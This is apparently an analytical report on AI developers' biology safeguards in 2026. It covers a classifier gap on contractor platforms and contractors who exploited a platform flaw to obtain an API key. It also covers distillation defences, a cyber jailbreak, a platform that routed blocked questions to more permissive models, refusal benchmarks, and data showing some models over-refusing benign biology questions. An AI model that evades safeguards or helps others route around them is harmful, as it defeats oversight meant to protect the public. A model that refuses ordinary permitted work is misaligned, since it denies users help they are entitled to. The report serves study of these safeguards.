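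Anthropic's other checks were not aimed at the contractor platforms either. Hackers in its bug bounty attack a guarded model from special accounts, so they had no reason to see those platforms. In February, Anthropic listed the services where its automated tests compare what the classifiers block, and the human feedback platforms were not among them.

Better system cards alone would not have solved the problem, because Anthropic's February risk report did not identify the gap either. Anthropic designed its risk reports to go further than the cards by covering its safeguards as well as its models, including models it uses only internally. It also said in February that it periodically reviews its deployed models across products to check that the protections still apply.

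Anthropic could probably have caught the gap with a simple test: list every route to a protected model, send a prohibited question through each one daily, and alert staff whenever the classifiers fail to respond. The hard part is making sure the list is complete. After reading the August report, thezvi wrote that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided the classifiers entirely rather than found a jailbreak.

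### The contractors who obtained an API key

A few contractors at data-labelling vendors deliberately got further into Anthropic's systems. They exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. According to The Next Web, nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

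The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifiers set to block. This shows why existing access needs a new review when a stronger model arrives: access that covered only older models becomes much more dangerous once it also covers the new one.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons, and would worry most about distillation, in which someone trains another model on the original model's answers. The new model can gain dangerous abilities from the original without its safeguards.

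Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them makes another model better at coding, cyber-offence or biology tasks that the company considers high-risk. One of its defences replaces some of the text that Claude writes between steps of a task with a shorter paraphrase, which leaves less reasoning for another model to learn from. To test its defences, Anthropic trained models on transcripts from its own products. ai.rud.is reports that the defences clearly reduced the benefit of this training in coding and cybersecurity, but that the results for biology were mixed. The defences may therefore do little to stop someone from copying Claude's biology skills.

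### Anthropic's August assessment of biological risk

Anthropic rated the current risk from known weapons as low but not negligible, and the risk from novel weapons as low with substantial uncertainty. According to thezvi, Anthropic based the second rating on estimates of a 1% to 10% chance that any one threat actor would attempt such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that a successful weapon would be used.

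Multiplying the three low figures gives 1 in 200,000 per actor, and multiplying the three high ones gives 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches these figures if there are about ten such actors. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, so the "low" estimate is very uncertain. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too small, especially the chance of use, because a weapon could also escape by accident. He adds that even a 2% risk per decade would be extremely important to contain.

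The August report largely repeated earlier material about the classifiers. The main new point for thezvi was that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, including the bug bounty. He doubts that even the institute finds nearly everything a capable attacker could. If he is right, the low number of jailbreaks from the bounty is weaker evidence of safety than Anthropic has suggested.

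Outsiders have not checked Anthropic's account of the contractor gap. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the risk reports but has not done so. An external reviewer could read the remaining red-teaming transcripts and measure how often Sonnet 5 misses a disguised question.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the gap, since outsiders would not otherwise have known about it. It said it disclosed these failures partly to encourage other developers to look for the same ones. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI and Google's lack of such reports is only weak evidence that their coverage is complete, because Anthropic's own documents gave no sign of a problem until August 2026.

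## What tests and misuse reports showed after release

Anthropic's system cards could not have revealed the contractor gap, and even a card without that omission goes out of date because it reports tests from before launch. A company can quickly change the classifiers and their rules without renaming the model. Anthropic announced such a change to Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, but a customer who reads only the original card won't know about it.

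Outsiders can detect some of these changes by sending a model the same questions at different times. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a programme that does this with biology questions.

### How BioTIER works

BioTIER is a benchmark of 542 prompts that 15 experts with PhDs wrote by hand and checked over three rounds of review. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sort the prompts into three tiers. They think models should refuse the first tier, 249 prompts on the highest-risk topics, for all ordinary users. They think models should discuss the second, 149 prompts on dual-use research, only with verified scientists, and should always answer the third, 144 prompts on benign biology that include harmless questions close to dangerous subjects.

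Each model gets a refuse score, which is the share of the 398 prompts in the first two tiers that it declines, and a permit score, which is the share of the benign prompts that it answers. Either score alone is not very informative, because a model that refused everything would have a refuse score of 100% and a permit score of zero.

Marshall and colleagues sent each prompt ten times to each of 52 models, without jailbreaks, tools or earlier conversation. They counted a refusal if the provider's software reported that a filter had blocked the exchange. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the answer contained what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, but a vague one counted as a refusal, which is fair to OpenAI's safe-completions.

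The refuse score therefore measures what a model will discuss, not whether its answers are correct or how well its safeguards withstand a jailbreak, a long conversation or a question in another language. It also doesn't reflect account bans. Ten runs of the hazardous prompts total 3,980 requests, and an ordinary customer who sent that many would presumably be banned long before finishing.

### Successive models on the same prompts

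The table gives refuse scores for some of the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Marshall and colleagues ran these first tests in April and May 2026 and repeated some on 2 July.

| Company | Model | First run | July run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4 | 28.1% | |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5 | 41.1% | |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | |
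| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 73.1% | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 73.4% | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 mini | 46.9% | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 9–12% | |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3% | |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

These scores show how each model behaved when tested, not at launch. Marshall and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 in April 2026, eleven months after its release, so its score reflects whatever classifiers Anthropic was running by then. That may be why Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 all scored just above 90%.

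Among Claude models, refusal rates depended far more on the level of protection than on the model's age. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, the two without real-time biology classifiers, refused by far the fewest harmful prompts. All the others refused more than 90%. The stricter safeguards also blocked more harmless questions. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the benign prompts and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. Most of the benign prompts that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were closely related to dangerous subjects.

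OpenAI's scores barely changed from o3 to GPT-5.4, which fits its practice of applying the GPT-5 safeguards to later models. o3 doing as well as GPT-5 is more surprising, because OpenAI had rated o3 below High. By April 2026, the High designation had made no visible difference on plainly worded questions. Some of the gap between OpenAI's and Claude's scores may reflect different rules rather than failures, since OpenAI and SecureBio may define acceptable dual-use research differently.

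Google's own documents leave open whether a separate classifier screens conversations with Gemini, but the test results offer some evidence. In May, every refusal from Gemini 3.1 Pro came as ordinary text, with no sign of a filter. By July, nearly all of its refusals were blocks by Google's API. Google had apparently added a filter or made an existing one much stricter, months after publishing the model card. The model still answered almost all the benign prompts.

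A high average score can hide poor results on a single theme. Even the best model answered six of the 12 prompts on one of the highest-risk themes, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons. Opus 4.8 answered ten, and 36 of the 52 models answered all 12.

An attacker can also choose another model. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months. If that is right, strict safeguards on the best closed models mainly deny attackers the most recent gains in capability.

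### Scores that changed after launch

Marshall and colleagues tested four models twice. GPT-5.5 dropped 15 points on the refuse score in just over seven weeks, and xAI's Grok 4.20 dropped 12. Only Opus 4.8's score held steady.

SecureBio then began testing models regularly. Most models' scores stayed flat between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but Claude Opus 5.5's permit score rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November, equivalent to answering about 28 more of the 144 benign prompts. Its refuse score stayed near 99%. Grok 4.7's refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80% over the month.

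According to SecureBio, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, so the wider biology blocking had apparently been extended to the Opus line. Opus 4.8, which had the narrower classifiers, refused 95% of the hazardous prompts and answered between 86% and 90% of the benign ones. In October, Opus 5.5's refusal rate on hazardous prompts was about four points higher, but its answer rate on benign prompts was about 50 points lower. People using the Claude app may have had fewer benign questions go unanswered than these scores suggest, if Opus 5.5 passes blocked questions to a weaker model as Fable 5 does.

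SecureBio attributed the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to the systems around the models, because the number of API blocks had changed. A 19-point jump in a week is unlikely to be chance, since Opus 4.8's refuse score differed by only 0.1 points between May and July. Anthropic also confirmed the general direction, writing in its 9 November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that it had "continued to reduce false positives" since releasing Fable 5.1.

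Outsiders still can't tell which rule Anthropic changed, or whether it retrained the classifier or raised the score needed to block a request. A change in a model's written refusals would be even harder to explain, because it could come from new training, new instructions or a filter that replies in ordinary text.

A steady refuse score doesn't prove that the safeguards are as strong as before, because a looser classifier might catch every plainly worded question but miss more of the disguised ones. Anthropic published no comparable score for its August update to Fable 5.

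### Comparisons by other testers

Other groups have compared biology refusals across models, using different definitions of a good result. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 protein-design prompts in sets of three. Each set keeps the same task but changes the target from a harmless human protein to one from a serious pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a more tightly controlled organism. The benchmark measures how well a model tells these apart by subtracting the model's refusal rate on the harmless versions from its rate on the riskiest ones.

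By this measure, Opus 4.7 did 65% worse than earlier Opus versions and was no better at catching the riskiest requests. Its BioTIER permit score was also worse, at least seven points below Opus 4.6's. Readers could not have predicted this difference from Anthropic's judgment that the two models' biology capabilities were effectively the same.

Weidener and colleagues count a refusal as correct for the riskiest third of their prompts, although someone designing a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on an antidote. They work for an AI-for-science company, which benefits if models refuse less.

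Their separate check on plainly harmful requests is more useful here. They wrote 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse and sent each one five times:

| Model | Refusals out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75 each |
| GPT-5.5 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34 |

The smaller models did much worse. Neither developer had clearly stated that its biology filters covered them. The true number of refusals for GPT-5.4 mini may be somewhat higher, because Weidener and colleagues used a program that looks for refusal phrases and could miss a harmless partial answer. But such misses are unlikely to account for a gap of 67 refusals.

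With AI agents, the danger may be in a file rather than in the request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

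Most of these refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model examined the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to alarming words. That is plausible, but the test's design exaggerates the effect, because the routine tasks were full of such words and the experts who wrote the hazardous tasks had avoided them.

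Agents sometimes detect a hidden purpose. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that on one task with a disguised harmful aim, Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the time, and Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time.

### The biology cases in Anthropic's threat report

Experts wrote the prompts in these tests by imagining what an attacker might ask. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes what some users actually did. Its biology section covers five cases in which research done with Claude could have supported weapons development.

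| Research | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|
| Grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked all the exchanges about the application |
| Planning experiments on bird flu | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application on poxviruses | Let Opus 5 draft it in about an hour |
| Collecting and optimising venom molecules | Let most of the work through |
| Redesigning toxins | Let most of the work through |

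The first case led Anthropic to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The platform then sent biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude had written most of the code for this, which the operator had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The platform thus automated the choice between models that worried SecureBio.

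The Indian Express reported Anthropic's claim that it had stopped the harmful activity in every case. That claim is generous, because Claude had often done much of the work before Anthropic banned the accounts. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, not for their biological work.

Anthropic says the classifiers let the last two projects through by design, since neither involved a novice making a known weapon. Opus 5 had the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8, which refused 95% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. But the poxvirus application was about weakening a virus, and the classifiers did not treat it as dangerous.

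Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm. It describes them as working scientists and withholds their names, institutions and countries. All the work was dual-use, and the scientists may not know its final purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. In the first case, Anthropic investigated further partly because a military research institute was involved, a fact that a classifier reading one request might have missed.

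Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. It wrote that most were "ordinary civilian science" and that some had notable dual-use potential, but it didn't say how many did. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, overstated the finding by describing all of them as potentially concerning.

None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos models. This may be because the wider blocking kept such users away, but Fable 5 had also been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common this kind of research is among its users.

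### Older models with lighter safeguards

Anthropic justifies the lighter safeguards on older models such as Opus 4 by saying that those models could not meaningfully help skilled users. It says it can no longer rule out such help from its current models.

The argument is reasonable for the model itself, since Opus 4 contains no more information about biology now than it did in May 2025. But people may learn to get more out of an old model by giving it better tools, as OpenAI did when it built ChatGPT agent. A skilled user can also give an older model the parts of a project that a newer one refuses. A test result from 2025 therefore needs rechecking if the model is still available in 2026.

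The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4, then moved to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic counts this as a success for its classifiers because they confined the researcher to weak models that gave limited and mostly clerical help. This assessment is fair if Anthropic judged the help correctly. However, retiring Sonnet 4 didn't end the work, and Haiku 4.5 had scored higher than Sonnet 4 on one of Anthropic's own virology tests.

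The more serious gap is in Opus 5, a recent model that Anthropic released with the narrow classifiers. Anthropic's explanation doesn't apply to it, because the company no longer claims that models this capable can't help experts. While Opus 5 remains available, users can switch to it when Opus 5.5 blocks a question. Anthropic could close this gap by putting the wider classifiers on Opus 5 too.

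## How quickly each new model shipped with the safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with narrow classifiers and, about two months later, Opus 5.5 with wider ones. By late 2026, all three companies were releasing models at that pace or faster. When a company said a new model needed extra biology safeguards, it generally had them running on launch day. The main exception was Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the classifiers stayed off through successive launches.

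### The releases and their dates

In the table, "Yes" means that the company applied biology protections beyond refusal training to its ordinary public service from the first day.

| Released | Company | Model | Biology status | Safeguards on day one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, as a precaution | Yes |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 | No blocking classifier |
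| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution | Yes |
| 1 August 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached | Yes |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss | Below High | Refusal training only |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 | Yes |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | High | Yes, for the main reasoning models |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 | Yes |
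| October 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | No blocking classifier |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Below alert threshold | Yes |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 | Yes |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | High | Yes |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | ASL-3 | Yes |
| February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below alert threshold | Yes |
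| March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | High | Yes |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 mini | Below High | Refusal training; no monitor mentioned |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | ASL-3 under the Opus 4 rule | Partners only |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | High | Yes |
| By May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | ASL-3 | Yes |
| 5 May 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Instant | High | Yes |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | ASL-3 | Yes |
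| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Wider blocking, as a precaution | Yes |
| 30 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | Probably ASL-3 | Probably |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | High | Yes |
| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | ASL-3 | Yes |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Wider blocking | Yes |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Biology safeguards applied; Critical in cybersecurity | Yes |
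| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Apparently wider blocking | Yes, according to SecureBio |
| 22 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, Luna | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| 30 September 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon (restricted) | Threshold result not confirmed | Yes |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Wider blocking | Yes |
| 10 November 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
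| 18 November 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Models marked "not confirmed" may still have launched with safeguards. Safeguards may also have differed among the models marked "Yes" or changed after launch. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched with mitigations in February, but SecureBio's tests suggest that Google added or tightened a filter between May and July.

### Four different intervals

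A company can be quick to release models but slow to fix or check their safeguards. Four intervals are easy to confuse:

| Interval | Example | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Between successive safeguarded releases | ChatGPT agent to GPT-5 | 21 days |
| Between restricted and general release | Gemini 4 Carbon | 13 days |
| Between launch and a major safeguard revision | Fable 5 to its new biology classifier | 59 days |
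| Between a coverage failure and its discovery | Anthropic's contractor platforms | About 11 months |

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and GPT-5 three weeks later, on 7 August. It could hardly have trained and tested GPT-5 in that time, so work on the two systems must have overlapped, and the gap understates how long OpenAI had to prepare GPT-5. Because of the earlier launch, OpenAI already had a monitor running in a public product when it released GPT-5.

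Google gave Carbon to a limited group of cyber defenders on 28 October 2026, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). It opened the model to subscribers, developers and businesses on 10 November, according to its own announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Neon followed eight days later, but the gap between the two releases doesn't show how long Google tested either model.

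Fable 5 launched on 9 June and received its classifier update 59 days later, on 7 August. The model was offline for 19 of those days, so the public used it with the original biology classifier for only about 40.

The contractor gap lasted far longer than any of these, and Anthropic disclosed it about four months after closing it. While it was open, Anthropic released at least five more models with these safeguards: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Reusing the safeguards let Anthropic protect each new model quickly, but it also carried the gap over to each one.

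### The preparation before the first activation

Anthropic spent much longer preparing its first set of safeguards. On 15 October 2024, it wrote that its teams were "currently developing and building" the ASL-3 deployment safeguards. It activated them 219 days later, so preparing them took more than 219 days in total.

The October plan already had the main layers of the system Anthropic described in May 2025, so Anthropic had the basic design at least seven months before it had a model it thought might need those safeguards.

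Anthropic decided to use the safeguards after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which left about three months before it released Opus 4.

By comparison, Anthropic released Fable 5 only 12 days after it published the Opus 4.8 system card. The 12 days measure only the time between two launches, so they can't be compared directly with the 219 days, which included building a new kind of protection. Fable 5 also needed new classifiers, which Anthropic had developed over several months while releasing other models.

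Reusing safeguards also let Anthropic launch each model without first finishing its capability assessment. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that determining whether a model has crossed the threshold takes longer as models get closer to it. Waiting for a firm answer on Opus 4 might have delayed the model for months, since Anthropic still didn't have one nine months later.

### Why some releases were slower

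Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. About two months later, it released Fable 5, a different model and the first of that class it made generally available. Mythos Preview itself never moved from restricted to general release, so the two months are the time Anthropic took to offer the public a model with similar abilities.

Cybersecurity was the main reason for the restriction. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners for defensive security work, then extended access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted stronger safeguards before offering such cyber abilities to everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cyber safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. The company doesn't say whether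 any of them had been working on biology.

Biology could have delayed Fable 5 too, but Anthropic avoided this by launching with almost all biology blocked.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

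The order gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood the concern to be someone jailbreaking the model to find software flaws. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Neither account mentions a failure involving biology.

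Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and did not give access to anything unusual. It found that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It argued that recalling models over such flaws would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. Anthropic ran these tests itself and is giving its own interpretation of a government decision, but a result that Haiku 4.5 can reproduce is poor evidence of a dangerous new capability.

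Anthropic nevertheless trained a new cyber classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day, so some accounts, including IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, put the suspension at 19 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds it to two weeks. Some US organisations could regain Mythos 5 earlier, after the government approved their access on 26 June.

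Anthropic revised its cyber safeguards within 22 days of launch, while the biology revision took 59 days. The cyber revision had the much easier goal of blocking one known technique, even if that caused more false alarms. The biology revision had to allow many more harmless questions without letting dangerous ones through. Anthropic admitted that the new cyber classifier flagged ordinary coding work more often. IBTimes UK reports that one benchmark group's debugging score for the model fell from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody had independently verified that result.

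Cybersecurity also drove the limits on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the release, rates the model Critical because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI likewise limited a specialised successor, GPT-6 Cyber, releasing it on 5 November only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Google's cyber-first releases of Argon and Carbon fit the same pattern.

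The reason for GPT-5.6's limited initial release is less clear. On the day Fable 5 returned, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The timing suggests that the government was worried about frontier models in general, but it doesn't show that biology prompted the request.

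Anthropic does keep one kind of model off general release because of biological risk. It offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has approved for cybersecurity or life sciences research, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*. This did not delay the public launch, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards, on the same day.

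### Whether fast releases left less time for testing

These dates could mean that reusing biology safeguards let companies launch models quickly, without waiting for new safeguards or leaving the models unprotected. They could also mean that companies launched too quickly to check whether the old safeguards still worked.

Good evidence supports the first reading. OpenAI used the same monitor, unchanged, for GPT-5, and most of Anthropic's later models launched with classifiers already in use. None of the delays or suspensions with a known cause happened because a company found that its biology safeguards weren't ready.

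If short gaps were the main reason for thin testing, the models with the longest gaps should have the most new tests. The published record doesn't show this:

| Model | Time since the company's previous protected model | Biology testing reported at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 days | Expert red teaming, uplift trials and automated capability tests |
| GPT-5 | 21 days | Capability tests, refusal tests and new red teaming; old monitor results |
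| Opus 5 | 24 days, counting Sonnet 5 | Automated capability tests |
| Fable 5.1 | 39 days | Red teaming, a crop-disease exercise and automated capability tests |
| Opus 4.1 | Under three months | Some automated tests, with no separate result for the classifiers |
| GPT-5.4 | About three months after GPT-5.2 | Capability tests, but no new test of the biology safeguards |

Fable 5 had the shortest gap after its predecessor and some of the most thorough capability testing. GPT-5.4 had one of the longest gaps but no new safeguard results. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but the amount of testing seems to depend more on whether the companies considered a model a major advance than on how much time they had. Fable 5 was a new class of model, while Anthropic saw Opus 4.1 as a small update.

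Companies appear to skip safeguard tests because they consider them unnecessary, so a slower schedule might not bring the tests back. Even the thorough testing of Fable 5 focused mostly on the model rather than its biology classifier.

Companies can also fit a lot of testing into a short period by using more people and computers. Anthropic says that it, two governments' testers and outside groups spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an update to those models, on 7 October, 15 days after documenting the originals. The card covers tests with difficult prompts, jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. These tests cover the models' general behaviour, but they show that two weeks is enough time to rerun a substantial set of tests.

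The second reading is stronger for tests that need time as well as effort. Anthropic ran short of time for such tests in 2024, when it still aimed to evaluate its models every three months. It finished one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means getting a model to show its full abilities). It also acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques. It released Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in the 84 days between 9 June and 1 September 2026.

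Outside testers can have even less time. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of the cyber safeguards during a brief initial testing period. Anthropic had not resolved this finding before the release, and a longer testing period might have shown whether the institute could complete the jailbreak. OpenAI also launched GPT-5 while it was still patching an attack that the same institute had found.

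Short gaps between releases affect laboratory trials most. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks just for their participants' laboratory work. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days after Fable 5.1, so researchers who started an eight-week trial of Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had 13 days to analyse the results before Anthropic replaced it. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company claimed the biology safeguards were as robust as before.
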